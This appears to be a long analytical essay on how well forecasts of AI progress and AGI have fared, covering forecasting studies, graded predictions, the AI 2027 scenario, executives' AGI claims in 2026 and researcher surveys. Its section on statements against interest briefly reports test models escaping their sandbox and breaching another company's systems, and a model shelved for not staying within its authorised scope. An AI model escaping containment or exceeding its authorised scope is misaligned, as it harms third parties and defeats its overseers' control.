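Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that gave a date. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. The horizon is the time between making the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 has a 20-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 2014 and 2026. By this test, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded,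 but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did.

Kott and Perconti found much higher accuracy. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists scored the statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true), making 637 assessments. The reported average was 0.76.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Result |
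|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Average panel rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts with dates | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A tested system, a product on sale or trial use, with partial credit | Average score of 0.76 |

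The scoring rules could account for much of the difference between 14% and 0.76. If a technology was forecast for 2020 but arrived in 2008, Fye and colleagues would have counted the forecast as a miss because it was twelve years off, while Kott and Perconti would have counted it as true. Kott and Perconti also accepted a tested prototype in any country, whether or not an army ever used it, so their score measures whether a capability or product existed, not how widely it spread. Their graders may have been the best-informed people available, but all were civilian employees of the US Army, which also employed Kott and Perconti.

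In all three studies, forecasters did better with computers than with most other technologies. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, and no more than 50% in any other field. Albright recommends looking for technologies whose capabilities keep rising while their costs keep falling, because lower costs let more people experiment with the technology, which sustains the trend.

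This partly vindicates extrapolation, the method that misled Kurzweil. It worked for computing because there was a measured trend with a known cause, and it failed for life expectancy because the trend was much weaker than he said. Forecasts about AI rely on both kinds of extrapolation. There are long records of computing power and its price, but none of how much computing power AGI would need, if computing power is even the right measure.

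### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study is still the best-known count of forecasts of human-level AI. They worked from a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a usable date. The earliest of these 95 was made in 1950, and over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the forecast.

The usual explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. If forecasters had been tracking a real date, those writing in 2000 should have predicted a much shorter wait than those writing in 1960. The pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because someone who learns from each decade without AGI would also keep moving the date later, as Davidson's model does.

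Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. They compared each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found that the dates did not tend to fall near the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Their third result, that experts' forecasts looked much like everyone else's, was a mistake, though people still cite it as proof that expertise is useless in such forecasting. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the result came from a misread spreadsheet. The public data did not divide forecasters into experts and others, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made an error.

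A hit rate for these forecasts would mean little. Until AGI arrives, any forecast whose date has passed is a miss and the rest can't be scored yet. By the stricter definitions the hit rate so far is zero, and it would be zero whether AGI were one year away or a hundred. The misses also aren't independent, since the most over-optimistic early forecasts came from a few researchers who knew one another. Forecasts of smaller steps are more informative because the dates for many of them have already passed.

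### Forecasts a year ahead

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partly right predictions. In the latest round, two of ten were hits and five were partly right.

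The State of AI Report grades its own predictions but publishes a reason for each verdict, so readers can disagree. For example, it had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It counts this prediction as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 came first on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, though it notes that the lead was on only one kind of task. A stricter grader might have given half credit.

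Many of the predictions scored as misses came true later. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked it as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collects AI predictions each year and grades the old ones. Of the eleven predictions she graded in her review of 2025, she judged one correct, one partly correct and nine false or probably false. The correct one was the sceptic Gary Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. Eight of the nine overestimated AI progress, including one that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months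 of improvement. The ninth was Taylor's own. She had thought that language models might solve a certain word puzzle but would probably still fail at a similar task that people find easy, and she concluded that she had underestimated their progress.

The sample of eleven predictions is small, and Taylor warns that it is skewed, because people who expect dramatic change are more likely to make striking claims about the next year. Commenters also disputed some of the verdicts. For example, they disagreed about whether a company leader who said AI would soon write 90% of code meant lines of code or useful work.

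Asking many people the same questions removes some of the skew. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 survey respondents' numerical forecasts for the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
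|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters had a reputation for expecting too much. Their forecasts were close on mathematics, too high on one coding test and too low on security, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion.

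### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional company automates coding, then automates AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many of its statements include numbers and dates, which makes it unusually easy to grade.

Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 themselves. For each quantity, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace and says most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

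OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland got 65% by averaging by category, so that the seven of the 15 quantities that concerned computing power would not dominate the result. If they had treated the 15 separately, the mean would have been a more flattering 75%, and the median 84%.

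The blog Second Thoughts objected that the most important quantity, how much AI speeds up the companies' own software research, had done much worse. The grading gave it a pace of only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure is low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup in April 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that they had believed AI was already making research 20% faster and expected 40% by the end of the year. If they later decided that the true figure had started at 5% and risen to 24%, it would have grown about as much as they expected but ended only just above their original starting point. Their reply is fair about the rate of progress, but they had still overestimated how useful AI was to researchers, the quantity that matters most to the rest of their story.

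In August 2026 the same group raised its estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts actual progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo settles on about 75%. Some of the increase may come from a change in what the estimate covers, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores. The group's largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. It also concedes that it was wrong about China. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, and as far as the group knows, that hasn't happened.

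Outsiders have graded the scenario too. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found it only about a month behind, with every prediction for August essentially true by the end of September. That verdict is generous, because five months of forecast progress had taken six, a pace of about 83%. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the group, follows 53 predictions, of which 44 can be tested so far, and rates 27 of those as confirmed, ahead or on track. It finds that most of the capability predictions are late, while several of the dangers came early. For example, the scenario had an AI finding serious software vulnerabilities on a large scale in early 2027, and Anthropic reported this of its model Claude Mythos Preview about a year earlier. The tracker isn't a fully independent check, because its author calibrates it partly against Kokotajlo and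 Lifland's own grades.

A pace below 100% may not have surprised the authors. Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In a comment under *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one author wrote that the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he saw about a one in five chance that progress would be faster.

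The larger problem is that the grades cover only the ordinary part of the forecast. A commenter on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things carry on much as before until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the first do not imply accurate predictions about the second. Second Thoughts itself says that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect slower, messier change make much the same predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland thinks evidence will distinguish the two views before then, though he worries few people will change their minds because of it.

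### Which errors recur

People who announce that something dramatic is about to happen in AI most often err by predicting it too early. Simon did this in 1957, and so did most of the forecasters in Taylor's collection. But Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the bias in AI may come largely from who makes the announcements and which ones people remember.

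Forecasters who worked from detailed models or scenarios have often made the opposite error. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when computers would be able to train a human-level AI. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, her figures for spending and the price of computing were close. But she assumed better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. She took the 30% figure mainly from one paper about an easy task on which most of the gains had already been made. This error and a few smaller ones in the same direction made the forecast wrong.

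Kokotajlo's first scenario, from 2021, also put some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024. Both happened in late 2022. Alexander, again the grader, thinks Kokotajlo got almost everything else right. That verdict deserves some caution because Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027*, but anyone can check the dates. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of how long a software task AI could handle was clearly too conservative by early March.

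The evidence on adoption is less consistent. The economist John Kay, looking back at Kahn and Wiener's list, observes that automated department stores proved feasible but nobody wanted them. The claim about Manus and white-collar jobs was a much cruder version of the same mistake, since it treated an impressive product as if it were a transformed economy. Yet the survey's forecasters, most of whom assumed fast progress, expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn. Because revenue doesn't measure how much work AI does for customers, forecasters can underestimate sales and still overestimate the effect on jobs.

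The size of the error matters as well as its direction. At 75% of the predicted speed, a development that *AI 2027* put three years away would take four. Simon's chess forecast was off by a factor of four, and the same error would turn three years into twelve. The smaller correction comes from a period in which existing trends mostly continued, so it is reasonable for forecasts of test scores or revenue. Anyone who applies it to AGI is assuming, as Simon did, that the remaining steps will be similar to those already taken.

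## The word of insiders

Many of the boldest claims about AGI come from people who run AI companies, work for them or sell to them. Some listeners trust these insiders because insiders have used systems that nobody outside has seen. Others discount what they say because insiders profit when people believe them. Both groups have a point, since most insiders have some private knowledge and something to gain.

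### What access and motive are worth

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that early results in mid-2023 convinced him OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, coming to terms with the idea that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, so for over a year a few people had good evidence about where AI was going that outsiders could not examine. This is his own recollection, though, and companies rarely publish accounts of promising early results that led nowhere.

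Access to an unreleased model gives insiders evidence of what a laboratory can do, but little evidence of whether hospitals will buy the product or regulators will allow it. Their advantage also shrinks once the model goes on sale and outsiders can test it. Even the people who train these systems don't fully know what the systems can do. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and that it is getting harder to tell exactly how capable the models are.

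A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, but it may still be true. In an invented example, a scientist with nothing to sell would announce AGI in 60% of cases where it had arrived and in 5% of cases where it had not. Her announcement has a likelihood ratio of 12, so it raises the probability that AGI has arrived from 10% to 57%. A supplier with a lot to sell would announce it in 95% of cases where it had arrived and in 75% of cases where it had not. His announcement has a ratio of about 1.3, so it raises the same 10% to only 12%.

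Neither announcement lowers the probability. The supplier's claim would count against AGI only if he were more likely to make it when it was false. That could happen if, for example, a company made grand announcements mainly when its products disappointed and it needed money, but anyone who argues this needs to provide evidence.

The supplier's silence would be more informative than his announcement. If he said nothing, the ratio would be 5 divided by 25, or 0.2, and the probability would fall from 10% to about 2%.

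### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might one day look back on it as the arrival of AGI, and ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (Asianet Newsable) quotes his most direct statement: "For me personally, I do think we're there".

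Brockman hedged this heavily. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

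Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not make the claim in its launch materials. OpenAI had much to gain from making it, so the omission is mild evidence that the company was not confident of defending it, though lawyers or worried regulators could also have kept it out.

Brockman had given a more testable description that spring, when he said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven but would manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Astra's score of 72.6% on one test of operating a computer is hard to reconcile with "almost any". In the five months or so after that interview, either OpenAI had moved faster than its president expected or he had become less strict about what counted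 as AGI.

The most direct declaration came from outside OpenAI. On 5 September Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Jensen Huang of Nvidia replied the next day that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would come online next.

Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and held $99 billion in shares of its own customers, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). If people believed Huang, Nvidia stood to gain both as a chip seller and as a shareholder. The article adds that none of this makes his claim false. Huang had been less enthusiastic about the term shortly before, when he described AGI on an earnings call in late August as a senseless milestone that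 AI had already reached for certain tasks (TechSpot, 2026).

Hours after Huang's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of large language models, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

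The complaint about evidence is the more serious one. Huang's stake in OpenAI would not have undermined a good published argument, because anyone could have checked it. But he asked people to take his word, so his interests matter. He also had no obvious advantage in access. Nvidia supplies and funds OpenAI, but it did not build Astra, and customers were about to try the model themselves. His post should have changed a reader's estimate very little.

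Some people who don't sell chips have also claimed that AGI is here, including in an essay in *Nature* in early 2026. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high test scores for flexibility in the real world and depend on weakening the original meaning of AGI. This dispute is about evidence and definitions, so knowing who profits would not settle it.

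OpenAI published Pachocki's essay on the same Sunday as Huang's post. Pachocki wrote that machine intelligence was starting to exceed that of humans "in transformative ways", but he did not say that AGI had arrived. He said internal results led him to expect progress to continue until AI systems increasingly drove their own development. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He called for extreme caution and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

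The Next Web presented Huang and Pachocki as reading the same model in opposite ways, but their posts show that both think AI is very capable. They differ over what should happen next, with Huang looking forward to more chips and Pachocki to more restraint. Pachocki's essay is better evidence about whether AGI is near because he had seen the internal results, gave reasons for his view, and reached a conclusion that a sales department would not have chosen. However, outsiders still cannot inspect those results.

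### Huang's different claim in March

Huang's declaration in March 2026 was about something else, the test of building a billion-dollar company. Roytburg writes that Huang chose this definition himself, but the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that Fridman proposed it and said it was perhaps ridiculous. Fridman meant the test to include innovating, finding customers and managing a team.

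Huang answered "I think it's now", then described something much easier. He thought an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, after which the company went out of business. He did not say this had happened. He also expected Nvidia to employ more software engineers, which would be odd if he thought a machine could already do the full range of their work. His March claim amounts to saying that AI can write a simple app and that simple apps occasionally make a fortune. That may well be true, but it does not support a claim that Astra matches human intellect.

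A few days earlier, Huang had told another podcast that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, sees a tension between the two interviews, because the remark about tokens implies that AI still needs a lot of human guidance. Both statements could be true, since a company might want its engineers to make heavy use of an AGI. The remark is stronger evidence of Huang's financial interests than of AI's limits, because Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens.

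### Predictions with dates

Insiders' forecasts are easier to judge when they include a date and people repeat them accurately. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions. People often leave this out and repeat the forecast as a claim that programmers would soon be out of work.

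He did not say whose code he meant. The longer deadline ran out in September 2025, and AI was not writing 90% of the world's code by then. Anthropic's own report *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That was eight months after the deadline, and Anthropic probably uses its own tools more than most companies do. Amodei was wrong about the date, but anyone who dismissed the forecast as sales talk and expected little to change was more wrong, at least about Anthropic.

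Altman's forecast of January 2025 was more cautious. He wrote on his personal blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Software companies did begin giving real programming work to agents in 2025, so the first part came true, although the words "might" and "first" made it hard to get wrong. The second part is more doubtful. In September 2026 the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, another OpenAI model, to move his old playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to babysit it for three hours. This one task is little evidence about the output of companies, but it shows that an agent can succeed and still need a lot of supervision.

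Kahn quotes a more famous claim from the same post, that OpenAI was now sure it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense of the term. The claim has no date, and almost no outcome could disprove it. Around the same time, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term".

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started the rival xAI, made a bolder forecast in 2024. He said that if AGI meant an AI smarter than the smartest human, it would come "probably next year, within two years". No such AI arrived in 2025, and the two-year deadline fell in 2026. Even Brockman did not claim that Astra was smarter than the smartest human, so by Musk's own definition the forecast has failed or is about to. Yet in May 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV summarised it as a forecast that AGI might arrive "within the next two years". Someone who read only that summary would not know that the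 two years had started in 2024.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given steadier dates. In March 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he told Axios that he expected it in 2029 or 2030. His estimate moved slightly earlier, not later, and still overlaps the old range. A steady forecast can still be wrong, and it is too early to check this one. Hassabis also has a company to promote, and he made his latest forecast after speaking at Google's annual developer conference.

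The dates in other forecasts have not yet passed. Altman said in February 2026 that superintelligence could come within about two years, and NDTV treated this as a forecast of AGI, though the two terms usually mean different things. Amodei has forecast systems better than humans at almost everything not much later than 2027.

These forecasts are too few and too selectively chosen to give a hit rate, since people repeat insiders' most striking predictions. Still, Amodei's forecast about a task his own company could measure came roughly true, though late, while Musk's forecast about intelligence as a whole was much further off. An insider who says a model will soon write most of the company's code probably knows something useful, but the same person's date for AGI depends on many steps nobody has taken yet.

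### Statements that cost the speaker something

Listeners can partly correct for motive by looking for statements against interest, which harm the speaker's finances, reputation or freedom of action. People rarely make such statements when they think them false, so they are strong evidence of sincerity. For this reason, American courts, which generally exclude second-hand testimony, can admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's own finances or legal position that a reasonable person would make it only if they believed it.

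A warning that requires a personal sacrifice is more credible only if the sacrifice is real. Even then, sincere people can be wrong, so listeners should raise their estimate of the danger only to the extent that the speaker is likely to know about it.

Pachocki's essay went against OpenAI's interests less than it might seem, because he hoped for slowdowns across the industry, and a general slowdown suits whoever is ahead. OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the release had put the company back in the lead for the first time in about a year. On the day of the essay, OpenAI also said in a post that its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research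 towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

He had also signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to pace AI development. Government limits would bind his company whether or not it was ahead, so signing went more clearly against its interest. He probably took little personal risk, because a company can't easily punish its chief scientist for a view it is willing to publish under its own name.

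Delaying a model costs money, and a company interested only in looking powerful would prefer to sell it. But OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it found that the model might cross its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

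OpenAI also had a selfish reason for caution. In July, models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Another breach could have hurt OpenAI more than a late product. In an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited that incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards.

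Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI worried about controlling it, but much weaker evidence that AGI was near. Pachocki himself writes that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability. A model that breaks into computers and ignores its limits might still be unable to do most jobs.

People who resign bear the most personal cost. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a period of work, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September 2026 before his shares had vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. This is hard to call a sales pitch for Anthropic. But the public hears about the person who leaves with a warning, not about the many colleagues who have seen the same systems and stayed. Their staying is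 weak evidence that they feel no alarm, because they have salaries and shares to protect, but they far outnumber those who leave.

### Warnings as advertisements

Some critics doubt that AI companies' warnings go against the companies' interest, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and powerful products attract customers and investors. These critics often borrow the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech. He introduced it in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that accepts a technology's hype but presents the promised benefits as dangers. For example, a critic who warns that an app can control its users' minds has believed the company's claims to advertisers without checking them.

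Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, who repeat such claims from outside. The argument about companies goes further, to the claim that they gain from issuing the warnings themselves. Parts of Pachocki's essay fit this. He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world will need them to defend against other AIs, so a reader who accepts his warning also has a reason to want OpenAI's next product.

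But advertising doesn't explain why a company would delay a model or ask for binding rules, since it can call the model frighteningly powerful without doing either. Pachocki asks for widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. Sceptics reply, correctly, that large companies can afford such rules better than small ones, but that only reduces the cost to large companies. By September 2026, the warnings also had support from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face, which had no reason to help advertise the intruders, had suffered a real break-in.

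A warning can be both honest and good publicity. Listeners can give little weight to the claim that a model is astonishing and more to a delay or a request for regulation. They should give the most weight to anything outsiders can check, such as the break-in, because then the speaker's motives hardly matter.

### The certainty trough

The contrast between Huang and Pachocki resembles a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers and scientists working on the missiles' accuracy knew the assumptions behind the official figures and were fairly uncertain about them. Officials who used the figures and were committed to the missile programme were much more confident. People who were alienated from the programme or backed a rival weapon such as the bomber were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty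 against distance from the work, the committed users form a dip in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

If AI followed the same pattern, listeners should trust the makers' doubts over the promoters' confidence. Some of the evidence fits. Pachocki, who runs the research, admits that his field has no satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside models, said in 2026 that his team keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling". Huang and Lochmiller, who supply chips and buildings, sounded far more certain. Marcus resembles MacKenzie's third group because he favours a rival approach, combining several specialised methods instead of relying on one large language model.

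The certainty trough is also poor proof that the makers secretly doubt AGI is near, because the doubts they express are about other things. Olah and Pachocki doubt that they understand AI, and Pachocki doubts that anyone can yet control it, but he does not doubt that it will become much more powerful. He has a "strong expectation" that rapid progress could continue. Brockman, who helps to run the company that built Astra, was nearly as bold as Huang. In the spring he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were definitely "going to go to AGI".

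Makers don't always see the flaws in their work. Myanna Lahsen, an anthropologist who spent years among climate scientists, reported in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) that people who built climate models could become too attached to them, and that scientists who worked more with observations were sometimes better at spotting the models' faults. In AI, Simon had helped to build some of the best programs of 1957, and his forecast was still wrong by decades. People close to the work know its problems, but they have also put years into it and would like to see it succeed.

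### Sceptics have interests too

People who make a living from doubting AI also benefit when others believe them. Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University, a best-selling author and a regular public speaker, and he sold a machine-learning company to Uber. He has criticised the methods behind today's models for more than two decades. If those methods led to AGI soon, he would lose a good deal of standing. Marcus would probably deny that any new language model was AGI, just as Huang would probably praise any new model that ran on Nvidia chips. Neither reaction alone should change a listener's view much.

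Marcus's arguments and record carry more weight. He predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users were disappointed when it came out in August 2025. He also made the only prediction that Taylor judged fully correct in her review of that year. His broader claims are harder to assess. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling, or making models larger and training them on more data, had failed to produce AGI. That was true, since nothing had produced AGI by the stricter definitions. But a reader could have taken it to mean that progress would soon stall, which did not happen in the next eighteen months.

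The two sides can each claim the same progress as support because they use "scaling" differently. When companies train a model to reason step by step, Marcus can say they have moved beyond pure scaling, as he said they must. Pachocki counts such advances as discoveries made while scaling, because they tend to come from people with access to more computing power. Their disagreement would be easier to settle if each said which methods would prove him wrong, and by what date.

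Marcus's later forecast has no date. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that, at an event in December 2025, he said large language models were not delivering the revolution that developers promised and probably never would. This is as hard to refute as Altman's confidence that OpenAI knows how to build AGI. Still, in an interview on his own newsletter, in which he disagreed with a more extreme sceptic, Marcus wrote that AGI would come eventually, and quite possibly before the end of this century.

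Forrester, which sells research and advice to businesses, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Its article says he helped write the 2025 definition of AGI, which is based on a well-educated adult, and then shifted the debate to a list of ten much harder feats. Some of these are indeed beyond most educated people, such as writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar. But Marcus drew up the list at the end of 2024, about ten months before the definition appeared, with Miles Brundage, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI. When Marcus cited it in 2026, he was returning to his older, stricter standard, so the fairer complaint is that he has two standards and used the harder one.

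The list is part of a bet between the two men about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose the tasks and the deadline in advance, and the loser must give money to charity.

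## Surveys of experts and forecasting panels

People who don't want to rely on one insider or one sceptic often go by what "most experts think", but that phrase can refer to very different dates. A writer in 2026 could report, without misquoting anyone, that experts expected human-level AI in 2042, 2050 or 2098.

Predicted dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence come from three kinds of source. For a researcher survey, the organisers write to everyone who has published in the field and combine the replies. For a selected panel, they choose members for their knowledge or forecasting record and question the same people repeatedly. On an open forecasting platform, anyone can make predictions, and the site combines them and scores each person as the outcomes become known. A researcher who knows exactly how a language model works may never have had a forecast scored, and even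 a platform's best forecaster may never have trained a model.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the latest round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so respondents had not seen the models released in those 21 months.

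The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. Other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%.

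| Survey | Researchers | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2016 the predicted date for all tasks was 2061, and it barely moved over the next six years. But as Grace (2022) pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, the wait had still fallen from 45 years to 37. By the end of 2024 the wait was 18 years. The predicted date in these surveys has moved earlier, whereas the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away would require it to move a year later every year.

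An older survey complicates the trend. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, defined as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Researchers in 2024 therefore gave about the same date for a much harder achievement.

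### All tasks and all occupations

The gap between the last two dates in the table makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 56 years later.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected AI to do everything better than people and the world to then leave it unused for several generations. AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. If the second question had been about adoption, such a delay would be a possible forecast, since employers and regulators might take decades to adapt.

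AI Impacts assigns the question variants at random, so different people gave the two dates, and the gap does not show that individual researchers contradicted themselves. Random assignment should also make the two groups' views similar on average, so the difference between the questions probably caused the gap.

One difference is that the occupations version first asks about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and has respondents name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date than someone considering "every task" in the abstract. This is only a guess, and Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. The gap isn't new. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, gives a median of 100 years until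 the full automation of labour.

AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of human-level AI will reach 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. The second question tends to produce later dates.

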